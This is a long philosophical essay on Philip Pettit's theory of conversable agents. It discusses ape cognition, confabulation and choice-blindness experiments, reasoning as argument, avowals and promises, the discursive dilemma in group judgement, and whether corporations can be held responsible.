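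Pettit's *Reply to commentators on When minds converse* (2026) appeared in *Mind & Language* in April, three months before O'Madagain's review, so it does not respond to that review. The reply gives a brief overview of the book and takes up some points from each commentary. The psychologist Hannes Rakoczy, who also wrote a commentary on the book, raises the broader, related question of how psychologists could turn the book's "armchair genealogy" into claims about real minds.

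Pettit's remarks on Mindscape in 2025 are the nearest thing to an answer. He accepts that animals update their beliefs all the time but thinks they do so automatically. A dog that sees a rabbit comes to believe there is a rabbit, but in his view it doesn't make an intentional effort to find something out. The apes in O'Madagain's experiment seem to be a counterexample, since they made the effort to look into a box before deciding.

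Pettit could reply that the ape is only trying to get the bigger reward. *Minds that speak decide about how to judge and what to think*, one of his 2019 John Locke lectures, describes an agent who foresees that judging whether something is so will give her a matching belief, and who judges partly to get that belief. An ape could look into a box without foreseeing anything about its beliefs. This reply would preserve a difference between apes and people, but it leads back to the second step of Davidson's argument, where having beliefs seemed to require thinking about them. It also sets a standard that people often don't meet. A woman who pats her pockets for her keys before she shuts the front door is trying to find something out, but she is probably thinking about the keys rather than about her beliefs.

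### A difference of kind or of degree

Apes and children seem to differ in degree in how well they weigh evidence, and the children aren't always better. Chimpanzees prefer strong clues to weak ones and discount a clue when they see what is wrong with it. In O'Madagain's experiment, apes handled conflicts in their own evidence better than three-year-olds who could already talk. If the deepest division among agents were between those that can respond to evidence about their evidence and those that can't, chimpanzees might well be on the same side as adults. The same question arises about adults who have lost their language.

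The exchange of reasons looks more like a difference in kind. Apes have some of what it requires. They make requests, and wild chimpanzees are more likely to give an alarm call about a snake when others in the group haven't noticed it. But none of these experiments shows an ape asking another how it knows, defending its choice to a doubter, or holding another to a commitment. O'Madagain's objection also largely doesn't apply to the second half of Pettit's story. Although an animal can learn to double-check by hunting alone, it can give up an excuse only if somebody might otherwise have accepted it.

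Children acquire this ability gradually, between about three and seven, and some three-year-olds needed only a little training to begin. So there need not be a sharp moment at which a child becomes discursive. Learning gradually doesn't make the difference between a child and an ape one of degree, just as taking months to learn to read doesn't make literacy a matter of better eyesight. But it does make the claim about agents more modest. The child gains a way of dealing with other people, and through them a way of improving beliefs she already had. If an ape took the stone out of the box to show a companion why it should choose the other box, that would be strong evidence that the difference is smaller than it now appears.

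## People who give the wrong reasons for their own choices

Adults can tell one another why they made a choice, which no one has seen an ape do. But psychologists have found that adults' explanations are often wrong, even for choices they made a few seconds earlier. If people mostly make up their reasons afterwards, what is supposed to set discursive agents apart may be little more than an ability to invent plausible explanations.

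### Four identical pairs of stockings

In the best-known study, reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked whether it might have mattered, virtually everyone said no.

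Some participants may have been too embarrassed to admit what influenced them, as Nisbett and Wilson concede. Embarrassment is a less likely explanation of another of their experiments, in which 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Those who had learned this pair were more likely to say "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words doubled how often people gave the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. But the students explained their answers by saying, for example, that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the word pairs had probably influenced them. These reports were also unreliable. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for at least one, more than twice as many people reported an influence as the word pairs could have affected.

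People also cite causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib, and found the extract just as moving. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it increased the impact, and those who hadn't read it predicted that it would. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their own reactions much as an onlooker would, by thinking of something that would plausibly cause them. They are right when the real cause is a plausible one, but not because they have observed its effect on them.

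Nisbett and Wilson do not claim that people are always wrong. They chose situations in which they expected mistakes, and they point out that the position of the stockings may have been only one cause among several. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests whether people know what caused their decision, while introspection gives access to the act of deciding. A shopper might know that she hesitated between two pairs and settled on the fourth, without knowing what caused her to choose it. This is a fair defence of introspection, but somebody who asks why she chose that pair usually wants to know the cause.

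### Defending the face one turned down

The stocking study shows that position influenced the group, but not which shoppers it influenced, since some would have picked the right-hand pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individuals who gave wrong reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

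In 354 such swaps, participants noticed at once 46 times, or 13 per cent. The detection rate rises to at most 26 per cent if it includes everyone who said afterwards that something had been wrong. Participants did no better when the two women looked very different. Some of their explanations could only be about the woman they had turned down, such as praise for her dark hair from someone who had picked a blonde. Others could only be about their original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the photograph looked solemn. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped photographs just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for photographs that had not been swapped. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice "choice blindness", and the made-up explanations are examples of confabulation, in which someone gives a false account without meaning to deceive.

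In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues present this method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many people had cited but nobody had turned into a research programme. Other psychologists have since repeated the experiment. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 32 people in Singapore noticed 17 per cent of the swaps at once, but by the end three quarters of them had reported at least one. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people noticed 34 per cent of the swaps with neutral faces and 18 per cent with sad ones. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents noticed about 10 per cent at once, while children choosing between toys noticed 51 to 63 per cent.

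Children seem unlikely to know their own minds so much better than teenagers do. They may care more about toys, or they may be quicker to complain. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) suspected that many adults notice the swap and keep quiet. They ran the test on a computer instead of using a card trick, and swapped 8 pictures out of 30. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs and pointed out 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the experimenters showed them all 30 pairs and asked which ones had involved a swap. The participants identified 83 per cent of the swaps they had not pointed out earlier, and rarely named a pair that had not been swapped.

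Ten of the 41 participants never mentioned the swaps during the experiment. Nine of these ten later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. One participant reacted to the first two swaps with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that" and then explained the choice anyway. Whether or not people mentioned a swap, their pupils widened when they saw the swapped picture, as pupils do when people are surprised.

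The evidence is less clear for faces, which Johansson and colleagues had used. In a second experiment, which used black-and-white portraits, the 23 participants later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils still widened, but an earlier team attributed the same effect to mental effort. Grassi and colleagues also accept that people may keep quiet for different reasons when a person deceives them than when a computer does. So choice blindness is probably rarer than the 13 per cent detection rate suggests, though some people do seem to miss the swap.

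If Grassi and colleagues are right, people know their choices better than the earlier experiments suggested, but their explanations are no more trustworthy. Someone who gives fluent reasons for picking one photograph, while knowing that she picked the other, is playing along rather than deceived about herself. Whether a speaker is deceived or playing along, a listener who takes her explanation at face value learns nothing about why she chose as she did.

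### When the reason is good but was not the cause

One reply is that giving a reason involves more than describing a past cause. If a shopper says she chose the fourth pair of stockings for its finer knit, her friend can test whether the knit is finer, even if something else caused her choice. If the friend compares two pairs and finds the same knit, the shopper has to give a better reason or admit that any pair would do.

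On this view, what matters is whether she responds to the objection, and nobody in the stocking study raised one. Nisbett and Wilson describe another experiment, by the psychologists Goethals and Reckman, in which people did hear objections to their opinions. High school students gave their views on 30 issues, including whether to bus children between districts to integrate schools. A week or two later, groups of three who agreed about busing discussed it with a fourth student, who was secretly working for the experimenters and had arguments ready for the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing ended up opposing it. The experimenters then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned them that they would check. On average, those who had favoured busing remembered having opposed it. None of them said the discussion had changed their mind.

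These students seem to have revised a belief because of reasons somebody else gave them, though they may also have given way to a confident classmate, since the experiment doesn't separate the two. They didn't know they had done it, so the ability to respond to reasons doesn't depend on an accurate account of one's own thinking. But the mistake could still keep them from correcting a belief later. If a statistic persuaded a student to oppose busing and later turns out to be wrong, she ought to reconsider, but she is unlikely to do so if she believes she was against busing all along.

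### Reasoning as something people do for each other

The psychologist Hugo Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber accept that people often find their reasons after the fact. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they argue that this is to be expected, because reasoning evolved to help people justify themselves to others and to produce and evaluate arguments. They distinguish reasoning from inference in general, which animals and people do all the time without thinking about reasons as reasons. So a chimpanzee that discounts a rattle as evidence is not a counterexample to their theory.

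The theory predicts that people will reason badly as speakers and well as listeners. A speaker wants to win others over, so she will look mainly for arguments on her own side. She can also start with a weak argument, since it takes little effort and her listeners will tell her if it isn't good enough. Listeners have to be more careful, because a bad argument could mislead them, but they also need to recognise a good one, or they would never learn anything from people they disagree with. Mercier and Sperber told Prosocial World (2018) that when listeners reject weak reasons, they push the speaker to accept or come up with better ones.

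If this is right, people should solve problems better when they can argue about them. David Moshman and Molly Geil tested this in *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998) with Wason's selection task, the puzzle about which cards to turn over. Only 9 per cent of students working alone chose the right cards, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six.

In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier compared groups whose members could discuss a reasoning problem with groups whose members could only show one another their answers. The correct answer, which was counterintuitive, spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only see each other's answers. This suggests that the discussion groups didn't do well just by copying their cleverest member, since seeing someone's answer was less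 persuasive than discussing it.

The theory also implies that people should judge their own arguments more strictly when they think somebody else wrote them. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2015). They gave 237 people five logic problems online. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and wrote an argument for it. They then saw each problem again with their own answer, alongside an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds. For one problem, the experimenters presented the participant's own answer and argument as someone else's, and a different answer as the participant's.

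When the experimenters described the trick afterwards, 53 per cent of participants said that they had noticed it. Of those who hadn't, 56 per cent had rejected their own argument. Of this group, 66 per cent of those whose original answer was invalid rejected their argument, compared with 41 per cent of those whose answer was valid, so the share with the correct answer rose from 41 to 62 per cent. In a second experiment, 174 people gave a quick answer before they wrote an argument, so that the experimenters could check whether participants improved simply by seeing a problem twice. This time, 58 per cent of those who missed the trick rejected their own argument.

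Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* objects that Trouche and colleagues left out the people who noticed the trick, who tended to be better at the problems. The rest may not have been paying much attention. Inattention could explain why they stuck to an answer they had never given, but not why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. A harder problem is that the experimenters switched the answers as well as the arguments. Someone who had been wrong at first now saw the right answer presented as her own, and may have kept it because it looked right on a second reading, without finding any flaw in the argument against it. The experiment shows that people can improve on their first answers in this situation, but it is weaker evidence about how they do it.

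In a further prediction that bears on confabulation, Mercier and Sperber (2019) expect people to put less effort into understanding the arguments of someone they don't respect, but to reach the same verdict if they put in the same effort. A competent audience should find a mathematical proof equally convincing whether it comes from a scoundrel or a saint. When Mercier and his colleagues presented equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources, the source did not seem to affect how people judged the arguments. If an argument can be good whatever its author's character, it can also be good whatever her motives. A man who opposes a new road because it would pass his house may still be right that it would flood the village.

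So false explanations do not make the exchange of reasons pointless. But Mercier and Sperber's experiments mostly concern beliefs about puzzles, and people also give reasons for what they are going to do. The man may lose the argument about the flood, say he now supports the road, and still vote against it.

### Finding out what one thinks and making up one's mind

The philosopher Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), distinguishes two ways of answering a question about one's own attitudes. One is to look for evidence about oneself. A woman in therapy might conclude from her dreams and sharp remarks that she resents her brother, although she finds nothing to resent when she thinks about how he has treated her. She has discovered her attitude the way her therapist might. The other way is to think about the brother and decide whether he has treated her badly. If she decides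 that he has, she knows what she thinks without observing herself, because she has just made up her mind.

Moran's distinction helps explain what went wrong with the stockings. The shoppers made up their minds about which pair was best by looking at the stockings, and no evidence suggests they were wrong about which pair they had settled on. When the interviewer asked why, they had to discover a cause, and they were no better placed to do that than anyone else. In the face experiment, a participant may have looked at the photograph in her hand and made up her mind about what was attractive in it. Her explanation would then be a sincere statement of what she now thought, though false about her earlier choice.

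But this defence has a weakness. If she can make up her mind about one woman and, a few seconds later, defend the other just as sincerely, knowing her decision doesn't help anyone much in predicting what she will say next. People usually want an agent's decisions to last longer than that, and Moran's distinction alone does not show that they do.

### Three ways of saying that one will come

In Pettit's view, other people can rely on such decisions because speakers give up excuses for not carrying them out. *The Birth of Ethics* (Pettit 2015) explains these excuses more fully. It begins with an imaginary community, Erewhon, whose members need a reputation for reliability, as the humanoids do, but use language only to tell one another facts. If one of them says that the berries on the hill are ripe and they turn out to be green, he can save his reputation by explaining that they looked red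 in the setting sun. If they were ripe but somebody else picked them first, he can say that the world changed after he spoke.

Someone who reports on his own mind has the same two excuses. Suppose Tom's friend Lena is opening an art exhibition tonight, and Tom doesn't turn up. The excuses he can give her tomorrow depend on how he answered her invitation.

| What Tom told Lena | "I misread my own mind" | "I changed my mind" | "I broke my leg on the way" |
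|---|---|---|---|
| Report: "My impression is that I intend to come" | available | available | available |
| Avowal: "I'm coming" | given up | available | available |
| Pledge: "I promise I'll come" | given up | given up | available |

The broken leg explains why Tom couldn't do what he still meant to do. It remains an excuse throughout because it has nothing to do with what he knew about his own mind.

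Tom can avow his intention because he doesn't learn of it by observing himself. He thinks about the exhibition, finds that he wants to see Lena's paintings, and decides to go. Pettit calls the result "maker's knowledge", the knowledge people have of what they are doing because they are the ones doing it. This knowledge is fallible. In Pettit's example, a gambler who has thought about the odds knows that a run of black doesn't make red more likely, but loses this belief in the excitement of the casino. He wouldn't say afterwards that he had changed his mind. To avow a belief like this responsibly, he has to consider the evidence carefully and also guard against the casino's influence.

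To promise, Tom has to be confident that he won't change his mind, and Pettit thinks that the promise itself can give him that confidence. Once he has promised, he has a new reason to go, which is to show Lena that he keeps his word. Even if it pours with rain and he has lost all interest in the paintings, he can still go for that reason and so keep the intention he promised. He could not promise in the same way to enjoy the paintings, since going only for Lena's sake isn't enjoying them. Nor could he promise to believe that they are good, because a belief has to respond to the evidence, and he hasn't seen them yet.

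Pettit compares giving up an excuse to placing a bet on oneself. If nobody ever misread his own mind, Tom's bet would be worthless, because he would be giving up an excuse he could never need. So the evidence that people misread their minds does not refute Pettit's account. If anything, it shows why Lena should prefer "I'm coming" to "my impression is that I intend to come".

At this stage, Tom loses only some of his reputation if he breaks a promise, and Pettit says that the commitment is strategic rather than moral. He argues that a community with such practices would come to hold its members responsible in the full sense. In *The Birth of Ethics*, a review of the book that grew out of the lectures, Witzthum doubts that such a story can explain moral concepts. It may show only the conditions under which people could apply them. For the present purpose, though, even a strategic commitment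 is enough to distinguish Tom from a thermometer, provided that he usually does what he says he will. If what he says has no influence on whether he goes, Lena will soon stop listening to him.

### Whether people live up to what they say

In *Is "Self-Knowledge" an Empirical Problem?* (1996), the philosopher Victoria McGeer argues that people can speak with authority about their own minds largely because they can shape them, and less because they observe themselves well. She suggests that when people say what they think or want, they then act so as to make it true. A manager who tells her staff that she welcomes criticism may not welcome it much at the time. But the next time someone criticises her, she has a reason to hold back her irritation and listen, because of what she said. If she does this often enough, she becomes someone who welcomes criticism. If she doesn't, her staff can remind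 her of what she said.

McGeer's view depends on the empirical claim that what people say about themselves affects what they do next, and some of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence counts against that claim. They describe an experiment in which people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides of snakes while hearing a steady recording that they thought was their own heartbeat. Afterwards, they went closer to a live boa constrictor than did people who had heard the same sounds without thinking they were heartbeats. Yet their answers about how frightened they were of snakes showed no decrease in fear.

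Nisbett and Wilson also looked for correlations between what people in such experiments said about their feelings and how they behaved. Two published studies reported the correlation, and it was about zero in both. Nisbett and Wilson then wrote to the other investigators, three of whom still had the data, and those correlations were also close to zero. But these statements about feelings were reports in Pettit's sense. Someone who says how afraid he is of snakes isn't committing himself to staying that afraid, and nobody was relying on him to avoid the snake.

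Choice-blindness experiments provide some evidence for McGeer's view. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), asked people for their views on political issues and secretly reversed some of their answers. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. When they rated the same issues again, later in the session and a week afterwards, their views had shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among participants who had been asked to give arguments for those answers. So giving reasons for an attitude seems to strengthen it, even if the speaker didn't originally hold it.

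Psychologists disagree about how general this effect is. Grassi and colleagues cite some studies that found later changes in preference and others that did not. They suspect that people who seem to change without noticing changed their minds knowingly and then partly forgot. In a related study, *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) report that people rejected a face they had wanted because they had reached it by the wrong movement. This mistaken rejection also changed their later preferences.

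Even if the effect is real, it supports McGeer only in part. Her view requires that people's words shape what they later think and do. In Strandberg's experiment, participants' words did shape what they later thought, but they became more committed to a position because they had defended it, not because they had found it to be true. An agent like this can be consistent without being especially reasonable. Strandberg's participants also only rated their views a second time, so the experiment didn't show whether their words affected what they did, such as how they voted.

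The best evidence about conduct concerns promises. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), the economist Christoph Vanberg had pairs of people exchange messages before one of them decided whether to benefit the other at a cost to himself. Many promised to do so. Vanberg then gave half of the deciders a new partner, without telling the partner, and let them read what someone else had promised that partner. Deciders were more likely to cooperate with a partner they had made a promise to themselves than with one who had received the same promise from someone else. They thought both kinds of partner expected about the same from them, so the difference came from having given their own word and not just from wanting to avoid disappointing anyone.

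This suggests that the reply works better for promises than for explanations. When people tell a stranger why they like a pair of stockings, they commit themselves to nothing, and there is little evidence that what they say affects what they do later. They are more likely to act as they said they would if they have made a promise to someone who relies on it, though some still don't. Explanations that include a commitment fall somewhere in between. If a customer says that he buys from a shop because it pays its staff well, he may be wrong about why he started going there, but if the shop cuts wages, his friends can ask whether he will keep buying from it.

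The friends matter because they remember what he said. In the face experiment, the only other person who had seen the participant's first choice was the experimenter, who was trying to deceive her. A friend sitting beside her would probably have told her that she had picked the other face.

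## A committee that has to answer for its decisions

Organisations keep minutes, so outsiders can often remind them of what they said last year. They also publish reasons for their decisions, reply to complaints and sometimes change their plans afterwards. This makes them the most familiar non-human candidates for discursive agents. But the way a group votes can leave it with no reason of its own, even when all its members have good reasons for their views.

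### Three workers and a safety device

In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) imagines a company owned by its workers. They have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a device that would protect them from electrocution. They agree that this is worth doing only if the danger is serious, the device would work, and each of them could bear the loss of pay. Suppose there are three workers, Alma, Boris and Clare, and after a long discussion they are ready to vote as follows.

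| | Is the danger serious? | Would the device work? | Is the loss bearable? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alma | yes | no | yes | no |
| Boris | no | yes | yes | no |
| Clare | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each worker is consistent, rejecting one premise and therefore the conclusion. But each rejects a different premise, so every premise passes by two votes to one, while all three workers vote against the conclusion that follows from the premises.

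Suppose the company records all four results, and a safety inspector asks why it hasn't bought the device. The company can't answer that the danger is slight, that the device is useless or that the workers can't afford it, because it has voted that none of these is true. Alma, Boris and Clare can each explain their own vote, but the inspector is asking for the company's reason.

The chair could instead take votes on the premises only and derive the conclusion from the results. The company would then buy the device, and have an excellent argument for doing so, even though nobody in the company thinks it should. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already found this pattern in courts with several judges, where lawyers call it the doctrinal paradox. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' views on every question or make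 sure that its own views are consistent, but it can't be certain of doing both.

A group that votes only on decisions and leaves the reasons to its members still faces the dilemma, because decisions taken months apart can also conflict. In another of Pettit's examples, a political party votes in March not to raise taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September to spend more on everything else. One member wants to pay for defence by cutting other spending. Another wants to cut defence and spend the money elsewhere. A third wants to raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's budget is workable, but each motion passes by two votes to one, so the party promises to spend more on everything without raising taxes. He thinks a party can't tolerate this for long, because it would become a "laughing-stock" among its own followers as well as other voters.

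### No voting rule is safe

The workers might hope that some other voting rule would solve the problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that a very wide range of rules can't. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two independent claims, along with the claim that both are true and the claim that they are not both true. Each member's judgements are complete (she accepts every claim or its denial), consistent (she never accepts a claim together with its denial) and deductively closed (she accepts whatever follows from what she accepts). The rule turns the members' judgements into judgements for the group, and has to meet three conditions:

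- **Universal domain.** The rule has to work for every combination of judgements that such members could hold.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference which member holds which judgements. If Alma and Boris swapped ballot papers, the result would be the same.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgement on a claim depends only on what the members think of that claim, and it depends on this in the same way for every claim. If exactly the same people accept two claims, the group accepts both or neither.

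Majority voting and a rule requiring two thirds of the votes both meet all three conditions. According to the theorem, no rule that meets them can guarantee that the group's judgements are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

A court with three judges shows why. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he did something that would breach it. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and the third finds both. So "valid contract", "breach" and "not both" each have two supporters. The rule has to treat all judges alike and all claims alike, so only the number of supporters can matter, and the court must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it also contradicts itself, because rejecting "not both" means accepting that there was both a contract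 and a breach, and it has rejected each of these.

The argument extends to larger courts. If two more judges join, one who finds both a contract and a breach and one who finds neither, each of the three claims gains one supporter and one opponent, so the problem remains. A court with an even number of judges might split evenly on a claim, and it would then have to accept both the claim and its denial, or neither.

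A group can escape the theorem by giving up one of the theorem's requirements, but this affects how the group can justify its decisions. For example, it can rely on its members' views lining up, so that the members could stand in a single row with those who say yes on one side and those who say no on the other, whatever the question. The majority of an odd-numbered group will then always agree with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. The three workers can't line up like this, because each is the only one to reject some premise, so all three would need to stand at one of the row's two ends.

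The group could also give up anonymity and let one person decide, perhaps only when the votes conflict. List and Pettit think many companies implicitly give their directors this power, unless the shareholders revolt. Such a group will always have reasons to give, though they may be only the directors' reasons.

The group could instead give up completeness and require a large majority. If there are *k* questions, and the group accepts a claim only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members do, its judgements can't conflict. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members reject any one accepted claim, so at least one member accepts them all, and her judgements are consistent. With four questions and three workers, the rule requires everyone's vote. The workers agree unanimously only that they should not give up the pay rise, so the company would reach a decision without accepting any reason for it.

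Finally, the group can give up systematicity by voting on the premises and deriving the conclusion, as the workers' chair might. This gives the group reasons for whatever it decides, provided that its members agree on which claims are premises. Someone who is surer that the company shouldn't buy the device than she is of any premise will want to reason from that conclusion to the rejection of a premise.

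### Checking a new vote against the minutes

Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, describes a more flexible procedure. After every vote, the members check whether the result fits what the group has already accepted. If it doesn't, they treat the vote as a straw vote and look for a compromise. In September, the party would notice that the new spending conflicted with its promises from March and June. It could then drop the new spending, raise taxes after all, or spend less on defence.

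But the party can't always drop an old promise. If it revised its record whenever a new majority found it inconvenient, nobody could rely on anything it said. So its past judgements often have to serve as premises for its later ones, much as Ann's remark that the cloth was red committed her to its being coloured.

The procedure has a drawback. If earlier votes always overrode later ones, the group's view would depend on the order in which it voted. If the workers voted on the premises first, they would have to buy the device. But if they first voted to keep the pay rise, and then agreed that the danger is serious and that the device would work, they would have to conclude that the loss of pay is unbearable, although two of them think they could bear it. They can avoid this only by discussing which result to give up, and so exchanging reasons about what the company should think.

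This discussion is important to Pettit's disagreement with Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes thought that every corporate body borrows its mind. A body with a single ruler borrows the ruler's, and one with a committee takes whatever view the majority vote produces. Pettit accepts this about rulers, but he argues that a committee can't leave its view to majority voting or any other mechanical rule, because the result may be inconsistent. The members have to correct any inconsistency, and in doing so they form the group's mind.

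Pettit contrasts such a group with the population of a country. An opinion poll may find that most people want lower taxes, more spending on defence and more spending on everything else. Nobody can reasonably criticise the population for this, since each person's views may be consistent and nobody has undertaken to make the combined views consistent. A party with the same three policies has to explain itself or change one of them. Pettit thinks that any agent must be fairly rational, but that a person must also be able to be held to this standard by others. By his definition the party is conversable and a person, because it states its views as its own and accepts criticism when they conflict.

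He adds that the members have to think of the party as "we". A member might know that a certain party has promised not to raise taxes and that its spending plans would require raising them, but she has nothing to correct unless she also thinks that the party is hers.

This account may help with Townsend's puzzle about how people could undertake to reason as a group before they are one. Pettit notes that the members can't vote on every procedure they follow, since each vote would need a procedure too. They follow some procedures because that is how the group does things and nobody objects. Three workers might therefore begin by keeping a list of what they have agreed and pointing out when a new decision doesn't fit it, without having decided together to reason as a group.

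### Why Pettit thinks companies can take the blame

Pettit argues that corporations are conversable agents, and that any conversable agent is the kind of thing others can properly hold responsible. He concludes that others can properly hold corporations responsible.

He supports the first premise with the example of people who speak with a company's authority. When a finance director signs a loan, she commits the company to repaying it, because its rules authorise her and its other members have agreed, at least by staying, to act on what she says. Some shareholders may dislike the loan, but they can't get the company out of it by claiming that she misread its mind. In the terms Pettit uses for individuals, she has made a promise on the company's behalf and not merely reported an intention.

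He sets three conditions for holding an agent responsible for a choice, and compares them with the traditional catechism's "grave matter", full knowledge and full consent. The choice must matter. The agent must be able to judge its options by standards it shares with others. And it must be able to choose as that judgement requires, because the judgement requires it. In his 2019 lecture *Minds that speak assume responsibility for what they do*, Pettit makes a similar point from the accuser's side. If a neighbour blames you for leaving a gate open, she assumes that you understand why it matters and that you could have shut it. If you challenge neither assumption, you accept responsibility.

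The second premise is doubtful if "conversable" means only that an agent can exchange reasons, as the six-year-old who argues about bedtime can. A man with a severe compulsion to wash his hands may also discuss the reasons against it, agree with every one and still be unable to stop. Pettit would excuse the man, because he counts an agent as fully conversable only if it can live up to what it says. This makes the second premise much more plausible but the first harder to establish, because a company must then be able to act on the reasons it accepts as well as talk about them.

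Pettit argues that a firm contradicts itself if it says it is unable to judge whether selling toxic food is wrong, because it couldn't say this without having the concept of wrongness and hence the ability to make such judgements. But having a concept doesn't seem to guarantee the ability to apply it. A tone-deaf man can know what "flat" means and truthfully say that he can't tell whether a singer is flat. The firm's excuse is still a poor one, because its managers can tell that poisoning customers is wrong, and any of them can raise the matter at a board meeting.

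A firm might say instead that it knows what is right but can't control its staff well enough to do it. Pettit thinks this may excuse the firm once or twice, but not after that, because a firm that can make rules and hire inspectors can give itself the control it lacked. The man with the compulsion usually can't do anything so direct, so in this respect a firm may be easier to hold responsible than some people.

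None of this excuses the people inside the company, and Pettit would often hold them responsible too. But each may have a fair excuse. One may not have known what would happen to the product, another may have followed an established practice, and another may have been afraid of losing her job. If nobody could blame the company either, people could set up companies to do profitable harm and nobody would have to answer for it. This gives outsiders a good reason to want someone to blame, but it doesn't show that the company meets the conditions, so the argument also needs the points about authority and control.

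### How to tell a company from an ant colony or a market

An ant colony also finds food, repairs its nest and survives the death of its workers. If the most basic division is between systems that pursue their own goals and everything else, the colony and the company may be on the same side.

Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, draws the line roughly there. On this view, an agent is a system that is produced and sustained by its own processes, and it runs down or fails if any of those processes stops. A company needs customers as an animal needs food, but its customers aren't part of it. Lewis-Martin's example is Apple, which didn't fundamentally change when Steve Jobs died, because he had only filled a role in it. A system can pass this test without conversing, and Lewis-Martin thinks even bacteria and plants seem to be agents.

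For Pettit, the colony may be an agent but not a personal one, since nobody speaks for it. Lewis-Martin asks whether a group is a single thing that acts, while Pettit also asks whether anyone can hold it to what it says. The two views are largely compatible, but they classify some groups differently. Lewis-Martin regards a group of friends as no more than the sum of its members, while Pettit includes friends planning a holiday among the groups that face the discursive dilemma. If the friends agreed in March to keep the holiday cheap and in May to stay in an expensive hotel, anyone could tell them that their plans conflict.

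A market is harder to classify than the colony, because people do say that a market thinks, for instance, that bank shares cost too much. Some theorists argue that a company, like a market, is only a web of contracts, and that neither really thinks or acts. Pettit replies that animals are made of cells, just as trees are, and that this doesn't show that animals can't act. In his view, a company has a decision-making structure that a market lacks, and this structure lets us predict how the company's judgements and actions would change with new evidence.

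That difference is less clear than he suggests, since share prices also respond to new evidence, often faster than companies do. It becomes clearer when someone tries to argue. Suppose an investor thinks the market has undervalued a bank. She can buy its shares or persuade other investors one at a time. If she persuades most of them, the price will rise, but those she didn't persuade can go on selling. If she persuades a company's board that it is selling a factory for too little, the board can cancel the sale, and managers who still want to sell will have to stop.

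An observer could test all three by presenting each with a conflict in what it has said or done. She can change the colony's behaviour by laying a false scent trail, much as someone can stop the robot by standing the bottle up, but she can't point out to the colony that the trail is false. With the market, she can't find anyone to write to. If she writes to the company, it may reply that the two statements don't conflict and explain why, or it may withdraw one of them. Pettit treats such complaints as one way for a group to discover that its views are inconsistent, so her letter can become part of the company's reasoning.

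One letter wouldn't prove much. A call centre with a good script can produce a polite reply that nobody else in the company sees, and a company that reasons well may refuse to comment because its lawyers advise it to. The observer has to check whether the company's later decisions fit its answer, and whether it responds to an objection that no script could have covered. This would distinguish a company from a colony more reliably than watching either from outside, but it takes time, and she might find that the company can be reasoned with about its prices but not about its pensions.

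### Who is doing the reasoning?

In 1246, Pope Innocent IV described the University of Paris as a *persona ficta*. Theologians generally took this to mean a pretend person, which had no soul and so couldn't be excommunicated. The lawyers, whom Pettit follows, took it to mean a real person made by human beings, which a court could punish with ordinary penalties.

Modern philosophers still defend the theologians' reading. Anthony Quinton argued that talk of a group's beliefs is a metaphorical way of talking about its members' beliefs. To say that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law, for example, is to say that all or most industrial workers are. Pettit answers with the example of the three workers. If they vote on the premises, the company concludes that it should give up the pay rise, although all three workers think it shouldn't. The company's judgement can't be a summary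 of what its members think about the pay rise, because none of them agrees with it.

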